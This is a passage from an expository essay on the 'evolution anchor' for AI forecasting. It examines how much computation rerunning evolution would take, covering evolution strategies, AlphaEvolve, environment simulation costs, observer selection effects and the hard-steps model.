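Dailey and colleagues tested how much this matters by ignoring 29 of the copies and moving the model a small step toward the best one. The model still improved, but significantly less than with the full method. Smaller mutations, which sometimes produced copies better than the original, also led to slower progress. So evolution strategies benefit considerably from combining information about failures, and their successes probably overstate what selection alone could do with the same number of trials.

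Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that EGGROLL's expected update gives the exact gradient whenever the error is quadratic, as it was for the taxi fares. They also halved the number of tests it needs for each direction. In fourteen fine-tuning experiments with equal training time, this version did better in eleven and significantly worse in none. Engineers are thus still making evolution strategies more efficient, by estimating the slope better from fewer trials. If evolution strategies eventually catch up with gradient descent, this will not count against the bound, since people designed both.

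### Mutations proposed by a language model

Another way to improve on natural selection is to keep selection and replace random mutation with informed guesses. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does this with computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process, which has four steps:

1. A person supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate program.
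2. The system picks programs from its database and asks a language model to modify them.
3. It compiles the new programs and runs the evaluator on them.
4. It adds the best correct programs to the database and returns to the second step.

The system can keep separate populations, or the best program of each of several types, so that it doesn't end up with minor variations on one idea.

In mathematics, the programs can encode possible solutions to a problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) cites work in which researchers used AlphaEvolve to establish new limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the shortest route through a set of cities. The language model could not have copied this result from existing text. Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), whose code is public, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five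 of nine benchmarks.

Informed guesses could find a new function in far fewer trials than random mutation. In an Avida genome of 50 instructions, there are 765,625 ways to replace two of them. Suppose only one of these gives the organism a new function, and neither change helps by itself. Random double mutations would take about that many tests on average to find it. A programmer or language model whose guesses were right one time in a hundred would need about a hundred.

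But an informed guess takes much more computation than a random one. A language model with a hundred billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a thousand words, so a hundred guesses of that length take 2 × 10^16 FLOP. In this example, the guesses save computation only if testing one candidate takes more than about 3 × 10^10 FLOP. The life of one of Cotra's worms takes 10^10 FLOP, about a third of that. Twenty-five years of activity in a human brain takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold by more than thirteen orders of magnitude. Informed guesses are therefore most useful when each trial is long, as it would be in a search for a system that learns over years. Training the language model takes a negligible amount of computation compared with evolution's total.

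The figure of one in a hundred is only an assumption, and is probably too high for problems unlike any that people have solved. A language model makes good guesses about code because it has learned from code that people wrote. AlphaEvolve's results therefore support Hobbhahn's argument that engineers can skip much of the search by building on human knowledge, but they don't show what selection can do without that knowledge. Nobody knows how much human knowledge would help engineers find a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

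Selection also needs a way to score candidates. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists uses of AlphaEvolve, such as scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits, where a computer can do this automatically. Even in such cases, designing the score can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. A search for general intelligence would need a way to score general intelligence, and a poor one could reward programs that do well on the test without being generally intelligent.

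## The cost of simulating bodies and environments

AlphaEvolve relies on an evaluator that somebody has to write and a computer has to run. Evolution needed no such program because the physical world determined which organisms survived and reproduced. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only nervous systems, so rerunning evolution on computers might take far more if engineers also had to simulate bodies and their environments.

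Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares simulating evolution to running AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A computer that runs AlphaGo has to keep track of the board as well as run the network. Similarly, working out how an animal's neurons fire requires knowing what the animal senses. A recording of typical sensations would not be enough, because an animal's movements change what it senses next. Sempere believes that a literal rerun of evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans, so he takes the anchor seriously as an upper bound. But he suspects that 10^41 FLOP is too low, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

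The rate at which a rerun would have to compute is

W + N × (b + e)

where W is the FLOP/s for everything the animals share, such as terrain and weather, N is the number of animals, b is the FLOP/s for one nervous system, and e is the FLOP/s for one animal's body and immediate surroundings. Cotra's estimate contains only N × b, which is 10^21 × 10^4, or 10^25 FLOP/s. It already includes the brains of predators, prey and rivals, but not their bodies, and it leaves out plants and bacteria entirely.

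### One world for all the animals

Sempere gives two examples of what W might be. Minecraft, a video game set in a world made of blocks, needs a processor and graphics card that together perform about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. A £1.2 billion supercomputer for simulating the atmosphere performs 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

Ahuja and Schmidt calculated totals from these examples, using an older machine, Japan's Earth Simulator, for the atmosphere. They got 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 for the atmosphere. They say both totals cover a billion years of running the hardware, but the figures correspond to 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million years. A full billion years would roughly triple them.

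The atmospheric total is also too high because it assumes that the Earth Simulator takes a day to simulate a day, when it took 1,518 seconds, or about 25 minutes. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that the true requirement is lower, and a footnote puts one simulated day at about 4 × 10^16 FLOP. Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 5 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second, almost the same as the figure for Minecraft.

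| Simulation | FLOP per simulated second | Total over 10^16 seconds | Fraction of 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^-14 |
| Atmosphere, with the Earth Simulator at peak speed throughout | 4 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^-12 |
| Atmosphere, from the operations per simulated day | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^-14 |
| Atmosphere, with the £1.2 billion machine running in real time | 6 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^32 | 6 × 10^-9 |

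Adding any of these to Cotra's estimate makes no visible difference. It would take 20 trillion copies of Minecraft running at once to use as much computation as the nervous systems.

But a shared world takes this little computation only if it is coarse. Suppose an atmospheric model that takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP divides the air into cells 10 kilometres wide. Halving the cells in all three dimensions gives eight times as many and also requires time steps half as long, so the computation rises sixteenfold. When the cells are about five metres wide, the air takes as much computation as all the nervous systems, and the cells are still far too large to represent a worm a millimetre long.

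### How much world each animal can have

Computing fine detail everywhere is wasteful, since most of the air and rock has no animal nearby. A better simulation would add detail only near animals. The computation it needed would then depend mainly on e, and the environment would take more computation than the nervous systems once e exceeded b.

The table shows this limit for several animals. The insect figures assume about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, the rate that Cotra's estimate implies for worms.

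| Animal | Limit on e, in FLOP/s | Compared with one copy of Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 10^4 | One fifty-millionth |
| Fruit fly | 3 × 10^6 | About 1/150,000 |
| Honeybee | 3 × 10^7 | About 1/15,000 |
| Human | 10^15 | 2,000 times as much |

The computation allowed for a human brain is therefore ample for simulating its environment too, but nearly all the computation in Cotra's estimate is for worms, at ten thousand operations a second each. If a worm has 60 sensory neurons and each receives a new signal ten times a second, about 17 operations are available to compute each signal, even if simulating the body takes none. Simulating the worm's thousand or so cells as well, at ten operations per cell per second, would use all ten thousand. Leaving the cells out is risky, because simple animals process a lot of information without neurons, for instance in their immune defences.

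Ahuja and Schmidt considered simulating the world only in as much detail as the sharpest senses among our ancestors could detect, but noted that this would leave out species such as microorganisms, which influenced human evolution without becoming intelligent. Simulating microorganisms individually would take far more computing power than 10^25 FLOP/s. Divided among the world's roughly 5 × 10^30 prokaryotes, that would allow each one about one operation every six days. Engineers would have to model bacteria in bulk, perhaps as a concentration in each patch of soil.

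One commenter answered Sempere by asking what 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s could simulate, since adding that much would leave Cotra's total at roughly 10^41. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each 10-by-10-metre square would get nearly 10^12 FLOP/s. The commenter compared this with a high-end graphics card and thought it was probably enough for detailed physics. Sempere replied that objects moving between squares would be awkward to handle, and that many interacting agents would make the work harder to divide among computers.

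Each square would also contain about 200 million worms, with 4,000 FLOP/s for each. The commenter also calculated the total if every worm had its own modest graphics card, at 10^11 FLOP/s. For 10^21 worms over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^48 FLOP, seven orders of magnitude above Cotra's estimate. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed Sempere's post, had suggested a scale for judging such errors: an extra 10% is within the model's precision, a factor of ten is a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 is a disaster. The factor of 10^7 here falls between a mistake and a disaster.

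The commenter doubted that the worms matter much and preferred to assign one card to each of 10 billion human-sized creatures. Each card could then perform 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic graphics. But if the worms' surroundings can be this crude, it is unclear why a rerun of evolution should simulate all their neurons. A search that skipped most of the worms might well take less than 10^41 FLOP, but it would also differ from evolution's search, which is known to have worked.

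### Simulating every molecule

The 10^60 FLOP estimate for simulating molecules comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by the blogger Meandering Moose. The blogger argues that it makes sense to count neural activity during a lifetime because that activity makes a brain more capable. In evolution, however, an animal's neurons matter only through their effect on survival and reproduction, as do its heart and digestive system, so Meandering Moose sees no reason to count the neurons alone.

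*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* assigns one operation per second to each atom. It assumes 10^28 atoms per person and 10^10 people, then multiplies by 10^6 to cover other life and the environment. Those inputs give 10^44 atoms, and simulating them for 10^16 seconds takes 10^60 FLOP. The post gives 10^40 atoms and 10^70 FLOP, neither of which follows from its inputs. Ahuja and Schmidt use 10^60 and call the published total a probable typo. It may instead be an arithmetic error, because the post also describes the result as about 10^30 times Cotra's estimate.

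Even the corrected figure is hardly more than a placeholder. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the factor of 10^6 has no explanation. If 10^28 atoms weigh as much as a human body, 10^44 atoms weigh about 7 × 10^17 kilograms, which is far more than all living things but only about a two-thousandth of the oceans. One operation per atom per second is also much too low. Molecular simulations usually advance by about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) at a time, so even one operation per atom per step would bring the total to 10^75 FLOP. Atoms also affect one another, so the computation required grows faster than the number of atoms.

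The argument is right that neurons have no special status in natural selection, but that doesn't mean a rerun of evolution has to copy every organ atom by atom. It could represent a heart as a single number for how much oxygen reaches the muscles, as long as roughly the same animals survived. Meandering Moose also does not expect anyone to reach the molecular bound, because engineers can learn from working brains. The post mainly concludes that forecasts of transformative AI should be more uncertain.

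### Specifying what to search

Simulating molecules would at least reproduce the chemistry by which a genome builds a brain. Any simulation that uses less computation needs a substitute for that chemistry, and Jennifer Lin's review of Cotra's report treats this as a separate problem. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, rerunning evolution requires three things besides the neural computation: a complex environment like the Earth's, a space of architectures like the one evolution explored, and a way to connect the two, for example by simulating sense organs and limbs.

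Lin did not expect simulating the environment to delay progress, given how good virtual reality already was. She thought it could take a significant fraction of the total computation but did not say how much. The total would be 2 × 10^41 FLOP if the environment took half of it, and 10^43 FLOP if it took 99%.

Lin worried more about the difficulty of specifying the space of architectures. Brains are complicated networks in which signals run both forwards and backwards. Their states change by more complicated rules than those of artificial networks, and their structure keeps changing during life. If somebody could specify a space that includes such designs, its size would give another way to estimate the computation required. She suggested using the computation needed to try every design as an upper bound.

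A bound based on testing every possible design would depend heavily on which designs are included. Suppose a design involves 100 yes-or-no choices, which gives about 10^30 designs. Testing each one for the length of a worm's life, at 10^10 FLOP per test, takes about 10^40 FLOP. With 200 choices, the total is about 10^70 FLOP. A smaller set of designs takes less computation to search but might not contain a suitable one.

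Lin later shared the review in a forum post, *A review of the bio anchors report*. In the comments, a critic described the disputed possibility as a special architecture in the brain, outside the space of current algorithms. The critic said that an imitation of evolution might exclude this architecture by mistake, or might search too large a space and miss it even with 10^44 FLOP. The critic understood Lin to give this a probability of about 50% and Cotra about 10%, and considered 5% generous given the history of AI progress. Lin agreed that the dispute came from different priors. She added that people who think the brain has a great deal of "special sauce" may find Cotra's whole calculation unpersuasive.

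### Cheaper worlds

Shulman and Bostrom consider the objection that intelligence can evolve only in something close to our ancestors' environment. They concede that simulating that environment with complete physical accuracy would be infeasible. They also reject letting simulated creatures act in the real world through robot bodies, because important evolutionary developments might take millions of years and the robots would have to survive and reproduce in the wild.

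Shulman and Bostrom think the environment that copies nature most closely is unlikely to be the best one for evolving intelligence. Engineers could design a world that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving instead of fast instincts or excellent eyesight. When they wrote, AI programs already worked in very abstract worlds, such as symbolic mathematics and simple game tournaments.

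Sempere's example of AlphaGo shows how little computation a simulated environment can require. A Go board has 361 points, and updating it after a move might take a few thousand operations. A network with ten million parameters needs at least 20 million operations to choose the move. The opponent, the most complicated part of the environment, can be a copy of the same network.

Simulations can also use simple bodies. Stanford HAI's *How Bodies Get Smarts* describes simulations that each began with 576 creatures made of a spherical head and jointed limbs. The creatures learned to cross flat ground or a terrain of ridges, steps and hills, and some also had to push a block to a target. They then competed in groups of four, and the winner of each group reproduced. All of them started with the same neural architecture and learning algorithm, so selection acted on their bodies. People supplied the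 learning algorithm, which a rerun of evolution would also have to find.

Cotra assumed that running the model would take most of the computation in training, and she added nothing for simulating the environment. This is clearly reasonable for text, images and video, which take very little computation to supply. She thought these data, perhaps along with mathematical environments that need little computation, would probably be enough for training, though she was not confident. If training required a rich simulated world, she was less sure that the model would use most of the computation, but she still thought it likely. In video games, the program playing the game and the game engine used roughly similar amounts of computation, and she expected that larger models could still improve in the same games.

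Her comparison with games applies to large models, though. A game engine that uses as much computation as the program playing it would use millions of times as much as a simulation of a worm's nervous system. Better algorithms also may not reduce the neural and environment computation equally. Suppose the environment starts at 10^39 FLOP, 1% of the neural total. If progress in machine learning cuts the neural computation by a factor of a thousand and leaves the environment unchanged, the environment will need ten times as much computation as the neural part.

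### What the replies defend

Of these replies, only the calculation with graphics cards supports an estimate of about 10^41 FLOP for a literal rerun, and it depends on simulating a very crude world for the worms. Shulman and Bostrom keep natural selection but replace the environment. That probably reduces the computation the search needs, but it gives up some of the evidence, because human intelligence evolved on Earth and not in a tournament of games. Ahuja and Schmidt stopped looking for the simplest sufficient world partly for this reason.

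Cotra's reply relies on the efficiency premise and on tasks that take little computation to provide, so it does not require rerunning evolution. Existing human text might supply many of those tasks. But the wording of her report makes it easy to assume a literal rerun, since it compares the evolution anchor with simulating natural selection from a primitive net of nerve cells. Yagudin found it unclear whether she meant a simulation of all of evolution.

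The environment objection therefore matters most to people who trust the anchor because they doubt the ingenuity of engineers. They cannot assume that engineers will find a clever way to simplify the simulated world. Even 10^48 FLOP, which allows for the compute of a modest graphics card for every worm, may be too low if cells or microorganisms need detailed simulation. People who accept the efficiency premise can keep the estimate of 10^41 FLOP if they also expect tasks that take little compute to be enough. Sempere recommended only small changes to forecasts, mostly between 0.1% and 10%, with larger ones for anyone who had relied mainly on the evolution anchor.

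## Whether human evolution was a lucky run

Even a perfect simulation of the Earth might fail to produce intelligence again if the first run depended on luck. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only that first run, and we can ask about it only because it produced intelligence.

Because of this observation selection effect, our existence shows that intelligence can evolve, but not whether it usually does. *Observer selection effects* lists coincidences that may have helped us, including a stabilising moon, a giant planet that deflects comets, and an unlikely chemical accident that produced cells. Any other intelligent species would also find such coincidences in its past.

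In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar rarely evolved, we would probably live on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth suggests that it is fairly easy to evolve. But we could not have lived on a planet where intelligence never evolved, so we can't draw the same conclusion about intelligence.

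If a rerun of evolution with the original amount of computation succeeds with probability p, success takes 1/p attempts on average. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil therefore suggested multiplying the bound by 1/p. The bound of 10^41 FLOP becomes 10^44 if evolution succeeds on one planet in a thousand, and 10^61 if it succeeds on one in 10^20. Erdil worried that this could make the estimate worthless, because it is very hard to show that p is not extremely small.

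### Two assumptions about observers

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom compare two positions. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class, which might be all humans or all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, observers should also take their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

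In their example, God's Coin Toss, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows the rules. You are one of these people, and you learn that your room number is between 1 and 10.

| Assumption | Before you see the number | After you see the number |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | Heads and tails are equally likely. | Heads is 100 times as likely, a probability of 100/101. |
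| Self-sampling plus self-indication | Tails is 100 times as likely. | Heads and tails are equally likely. |

Under the self-sampling assumption alone, your existence is not evidence about how the coin landed, because everyone in the reference class exists either way. Finding that you are in one of the first ten rooms favours heads by 100 to 1, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people are after tails. The self-indication assumption favours tails by 100 to 1 before you learn your room number, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning the room number then exactly cancels this advantage.

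The rooms in this example correspond to planets. Suppose intelligence evolves either on most planets with life or on one in 10^1000. On the self-sampling assumption, with intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence does not favour either hypothesis, since all intelligent beings come from planets where intelligence evolved. The self-indication assumption favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10^1000, because easy evolution would produce that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepted this assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve, even if all other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times more likely.

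The self-indication assumption favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, but only up to a point. We live on a planet about 4.5 billion years old and see no aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly almost everywhere, fewer observers might be in our situation, because many civilisations would arise on younger planets and some might colonise other planets before intelligent life could evolve there. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the assumption still allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. A moderate correction to the anchor would therefore be compatible with it.

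Many people also find the assumption too powerful, because anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain that we live in one. Erdil rejects the assumption as unjustifiable. The self-sampling assumption avoids this result, but its conclusions depend on the choice of reference class. In the coin toss, someone whose reference class includes only people in the first ten rooms would learn nothing from the room number.

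Shulman treats the Earth as a random sample from all planets with civilisations. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation (biological sonar) exists on 1% or on 100% of such planets. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. The same reasoning can help us estimate how likely intelligence was to evolve, if we look at features of the Earth's history that a civilisation's existence does not guarantee.

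### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The ancestors of any civilisation must have evolved everything intelligence requires at least once, but other lineages need not have evolved any of it independently. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar abilities, is therefore evidence that those abilities are not extremely hard to evolve.

Octopuses were among Moravec's examples. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and was also an ancestor of nematodes. Octopuses evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they can remember, communicate visually and use tools.

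Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can pass the mirror test, which measures whether an animal recognises its own reflection.

These cases suggest that no extraordinary luck was necessary to get from a primitive nervous system to complex learning and tool use. This rules out one way in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve, and so lowers the total probability that it was hard. The change may be modest, however. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, with 10% for each of four possible obstacles:

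- suitable conditions on the planet
- the first nervous systems
- the development from those to brains like a crow's
- the development from there to human intelligence

If convergent evolution rules out the third obstacle, the probability of hard evolution falls only to 33%, because it still accounts for 30 of the remaining 90 percentage points.

Octopuses, crows and humans may also have benefited from the same luck. They share a planet, and their common ancestor already had a nervous system, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. That ancestor may also have had some less visible feature that later made large brains possible. Eyes, for example, developed separately in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes that a common ancestor already had. If large brains became worthwhile for mammals and birds only after an asteroid killed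 most of the dinosaurs, then crows, elephants and humans also all owe their intelligence to that more recent accident.

An animal can also behave intelligently without a brain design that could evolve into one like ours. Chess programs play far better than people, but their algorithms do not adapt easily to other tasks. If the algorithms in an octopus's brain have similar limits, how easily they evolved is poor evidence of how easily human-level intelligence could evolve.

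Shulman draws three possible conclusions from the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there are nervous systems. Getting from the abilities of chimpanzees, crows or octopuses to those of humans may be hard. Or the brain architecture of the common ancestor may have been unusually easy to extend, in which case the luck came before any of these animals existed. No other species has reached human-level thought, although humans may have prevented this by getting there first.

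### What the timing of evolution reveals

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligent life is rare. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the warming Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in somewhat more than a billion years. If intelligence typically evolved in far less time than a planet stays habitable, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. The typical time could instead be close to the Earth's habitable period, but that would be a coincidence if evolution and the Sun's lifetime are unrelated. Carter thought it more likely that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. Most planets would then never produce it, and the few exceptions would often do so late.

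This reasoning led to the idea of a hard step, an evolutionary transition expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. Hanson illustrates what a successful history with hard steps looks like using five locks that people have an hour to open. The locks have from one to five dials, so opening them takes an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. With no deadline, one could usually tell the locks apart by how long people took to open them.

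With the one-hour deadline, the times in a successful attempt might be 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks still open noticeably faster than the rest. The other three look about equally difficult, although without a deadline one takes a hundred times as long on average as another. A very hard lock is about as likely to open in the first minute as in any other, so if it opens before the deadline, the time it took depends almost entirely on how much time was available.

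The same model gives a formula for how likely success is. Suppose a step has a small constant chance λ₁ of happening in each unit of time. Its chance of happening within time t is then about λ₁t. If a second step with chance λ₂ can begin only after the first, which happens at time s, it has only t − s left. Adding up the possibilities for every s gives λ₁λ₂t²/2. For n steps in order, the chance is about

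λ₁ × λ₂ × ... × λₙ × t^n / n!

The chance of finishing therefore grows as t^n. Doubling the time doubles the chance if there is one hard step and multiplies it by 128 if there are seven.

Among planets where intelligence evolves within the habitable period T, the fraction where it evolves by time t is (t/T)^n, because the λs cancel out. Shulman and Bostrom report Hanson's calculation that, with 1.1 billion habitable years left and seven hard steps, only 21% of these planets would have produced intelligence as early as the Earth did. The formula gives the same result if the Earth has been habitable for 4.4 billion years out of a total of 5.5 billion, since t/T is then 0.8 and 0.8^7 is 0.21.

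| Hard steps | Successful planets at least as early as the Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 × 10^-10 |

Shulman concludes that there were probably between zero and seven hard steps. The limit depends on how long the Earth will remain habitable. Carter assumed a total of ten billion years and allowed only one or two hard steps, as Mills, Macalady and colleagues explain in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024). Later models give life on Earth another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. With 1.9 billion, the figure for seven steps falls from 21% to 8%.

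A history that depended on hundreds of hard steps is therefore very unlikely. But the timing limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. A single step that happens on one planet in 10^1000 fits the Earth's history as well as a step that happens on one planet in a hundred.

The timing also can't reveal some kinds of luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that most planets quickly evolve a nervous system that cannot develop into anything like a human brain, and that animals with it fill the niches where a better type might have evolved. Only a few lucky planets start with the better type, and evolution there would follow the same timetable as if no luck had been needed.

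### Hard steps since the split from chimpanzees

On planets where intelligence evolves, hard steps tend to be spread across the planet's whole history, so a short period is unlikely to contain several. Suppose there were seven hard steps, and the last, which completed human intelligence, happened recently. The other six could have happened at any time in the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that at least one of them happened in the six million years since our split from chimpanzees is about 6 × 6/4,400, or 0.8%.

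Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that at most one hard step happened in those six million years. Shulman thinks more than one is unlikely even since the first primates, which he dates to between 55 and 85 million years ago. By the same calculation, the chance of a second hard step in that time is about 7% to 11%.

Erdil thinks the transition from apes to humans happened too quickly to be a hard step. That follows if only apes could have made the transition, because the wait would then have lasted just a few million years, and hard steps usually take hundreds of millions. But earlier animals may also have had a tiny chance of making it, in which case the wait could have been very long and happened to end with our ancestors.

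*Computation complexity of AGI design* describes another way a hard step could have happened between chimpanzees and humans. It divides intelligence into an easy module, which natural selection can improve in the ordinary way, and a hard module, which appears by sheer luck. Until the hard module appears, a rough substitute does a similar job much less well and in a narrower domain. The easy module would already work with this substitute, so a single lucky change could make a large difference.

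For AI, the position of the hard steps may matter more than their number, because engineers can skip steps such as the origin of multicellular life. Shulman points out that engineers can also study the nervous systems of animals. If there was a hard step between chimpanzees and humans, they could study the result in only one species. He adds that there might also be little warning between chimpanzee-level AI and human-level AI.

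### A history without hard steps

Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They listed the five most popular candidates from earlier proposals: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. They concede that the timing fits the model. The candidates are 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the model predicts about 0.92 billion years for five hard steps in 5.5 billion years.

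Carter could not think of anything that would have delayed intelligence for so long if it evolves quickly, so he dismissed the idea that it does. Mills and colleagues propose that a lack of oxygen caused the delay. People need at least 53% to 59% of the present oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago. Humans therefore could not have lived on Earth during the first 91% of its history, however easily intelligence evolves. Animals and cells with a nucleus also needed oxygen, though much less, and probably could not have evolved in the first half of Earth's history.

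The main evidence that the five candidates are improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues give two other possible explanations. The first success may have prevented others, as when early life filled the atmosphere with oxygen and destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Or a transition may have happened several times, and all but one of the resulting lineages died out without leaving a recognisable trace.

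Photosynthesis illustrates how such evidence could disappear. Plants and algae can photosynthesise because an ancient cell took in a bacterium, which biologists long regarded as a unique event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures separately, between 90 and 140 million years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than half a million species of land plants. If these amoebas had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that such an event had happened twice.

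If Mills and colleagues are right, a planet with the right conditions will probably produce something like human intelligence, and the evolution anchor needs little or no correction for luck. They claim only to have described a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it. One test is to examine the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. If there are no hard steps, atmospheres like those of the Earth's early, middle and recent history should all be common, depending on a planet's age. Oxygen might still have required luck, but that would not affect engineers building AI, since computers don't need oxygen.

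Their explanation weakens the estimate of how many hard steps there were, because that estimate assumes the Earth was equally suitable for every step throughout its history. But even under their explanation, several hard steps late in the evolution of brains seem unlikely. Suppose humans could have lived on Earth from 400 million years ago until 1.1 billion years from now. We then arrived 27% of the way through that period. If one hard step had to happen within it, 27% of the planets that completed the step in time would have done so as early as we did. With two hard steps, the figure is 7%, and with three it is 2%. Steps before that period, such as the origin of neurons, could still have been hard.

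Defenders of the hard-steps model do not appear to have published a formal reply. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses the challenge but focuses on two possible bottlenecks, the genetic code and symbolic language. These are close to the two steps Carter first proposed, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development.

### How much to correct the anchor

Multiplying the anchor by the number of planets assumes that engineers would run many separate copies of evolution, each for as long as the original. A commenter on Erdil's post, whom Ahuja and Schmidt identify as John Schulman, pointed out that one long run is far more useful than many independent runs with the same total computation. For example, if a burglar has an hour to pick two hard locks on the way to a safe, sending a second burglar for an hour roughly doubles the chance of success, but giving the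 first burglar a second hour roughly quadruples it, because he keeps whatever progress he has made.

Erdil used the t^n rule to estimate how much longer evolution would have to run. He started from Hanson's model of "grabby aliens", civilisations that expand through space, which puts their origins about a billion light-years apart. Erdil estimated that a cube of that width contains about 10^20 planets, so a given planet's chance of producing such a civilisation in ten billion years is about 10^-20. With ten hard steps, running evolution 100 times as long multiplies that chance by 100^10, or 10^20, which makes success about as likely as failure.

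With n hard steps, the correction is therefore about 20/n orders of magnitude. The table applies it to Cotra's estimate.

| Hard steps | Correction in orders of magnitude | Corrected anchor in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10 | 10^51 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 2 | 10^43 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 5 × 10^42 |

According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil concludes that the correction is at most six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to as much as 10^47 FLOP. They also report that Hanson estimates about six hard steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. Erdil's six-order maximum roughly matches the low end of Hanson's range.

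But the correction could exceed six orders of magnitude even if the numbers of planets and steps are right, because the 20/n rule works only if the steps are about equally hard. Suppose that five of six steps have a 1% chance each and the sixth has a chance of one in 10^10. The combined chance is still 10^-20. A run 100 times as long makes the first five steps likely, but the sixth needs a run ten billion times as long, so the correction is ten orders of magnitude instead of 3.3. We could not tell from the Earth's history which case is true, because hard steps take similar amounts of time on planets where they all succeed.

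The figure of 10^20 planets is also doubtful. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says that criticism by Mills and colleagues has reduced the impact of the grabby aliens model. If intelligence is common, the correction shrinks or disappears. But without an estimate of how far apart civilisations are, it has no upper limit. Erdil noted that in an infinite universe, observers would still exist even if the number of planets per success were arbitrarily large.

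Engineers also need to repeat only the steps that matter for AI. Of the five popular candidates, only the origin of *Homo sapiens* is mainly about intelligence. If each of the five had a one in 10,000 chance of happening, engineers who could skip the first four would need about 10^4 times the original computation, or 10^45 FLOP. That figure would fall to the original 10^41 FLOP if the first four steps accounted for all the luck, and rise to 10^61 FLOP if the last one did.

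Ahuja and Schmidt also report an argument by Erdil that would remove the correction. If everything relevant to general intelligence evolved within the last ten million years, it probably evolved too quickly to include a hard step. The argument depends on when the difficult part of intelligence evolved. Shulman thought some hard steps might have come early without being noticeable at the time, such as a neural architecture that happened to scale well.

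## Whether human cognition might resist rediscovery

If human evolution did depend on rare luck, the change that set human thought apart from that of other clever animals is an obvious place to look for it. The cognitive uniqueness objection turns this suspicion into an argument against the bound:

1. Many lineages evolved clever animals, among them crows, elephants and octopuses.
2. Only one lineage evolved language, science and a culture in which knowledge accumulates over generations.
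3. That ability may depend on something rare, which another search could easily miss.
4. A search could therefore spend the anchor's whole 10^41 FLOP and stop at the level of a crow.

More computation might not be enough for an evolutionary search to rediscover human cognition. If no series of small improvements leads from a crow's way of thinking to a person's, another 10^41 FLOP might only produce crows that are slightly better at finding food. Engineers also can't skip this step the way they can skip photosynthesis, because a transformative system will probably need some equivalent of whatever lets people do science.

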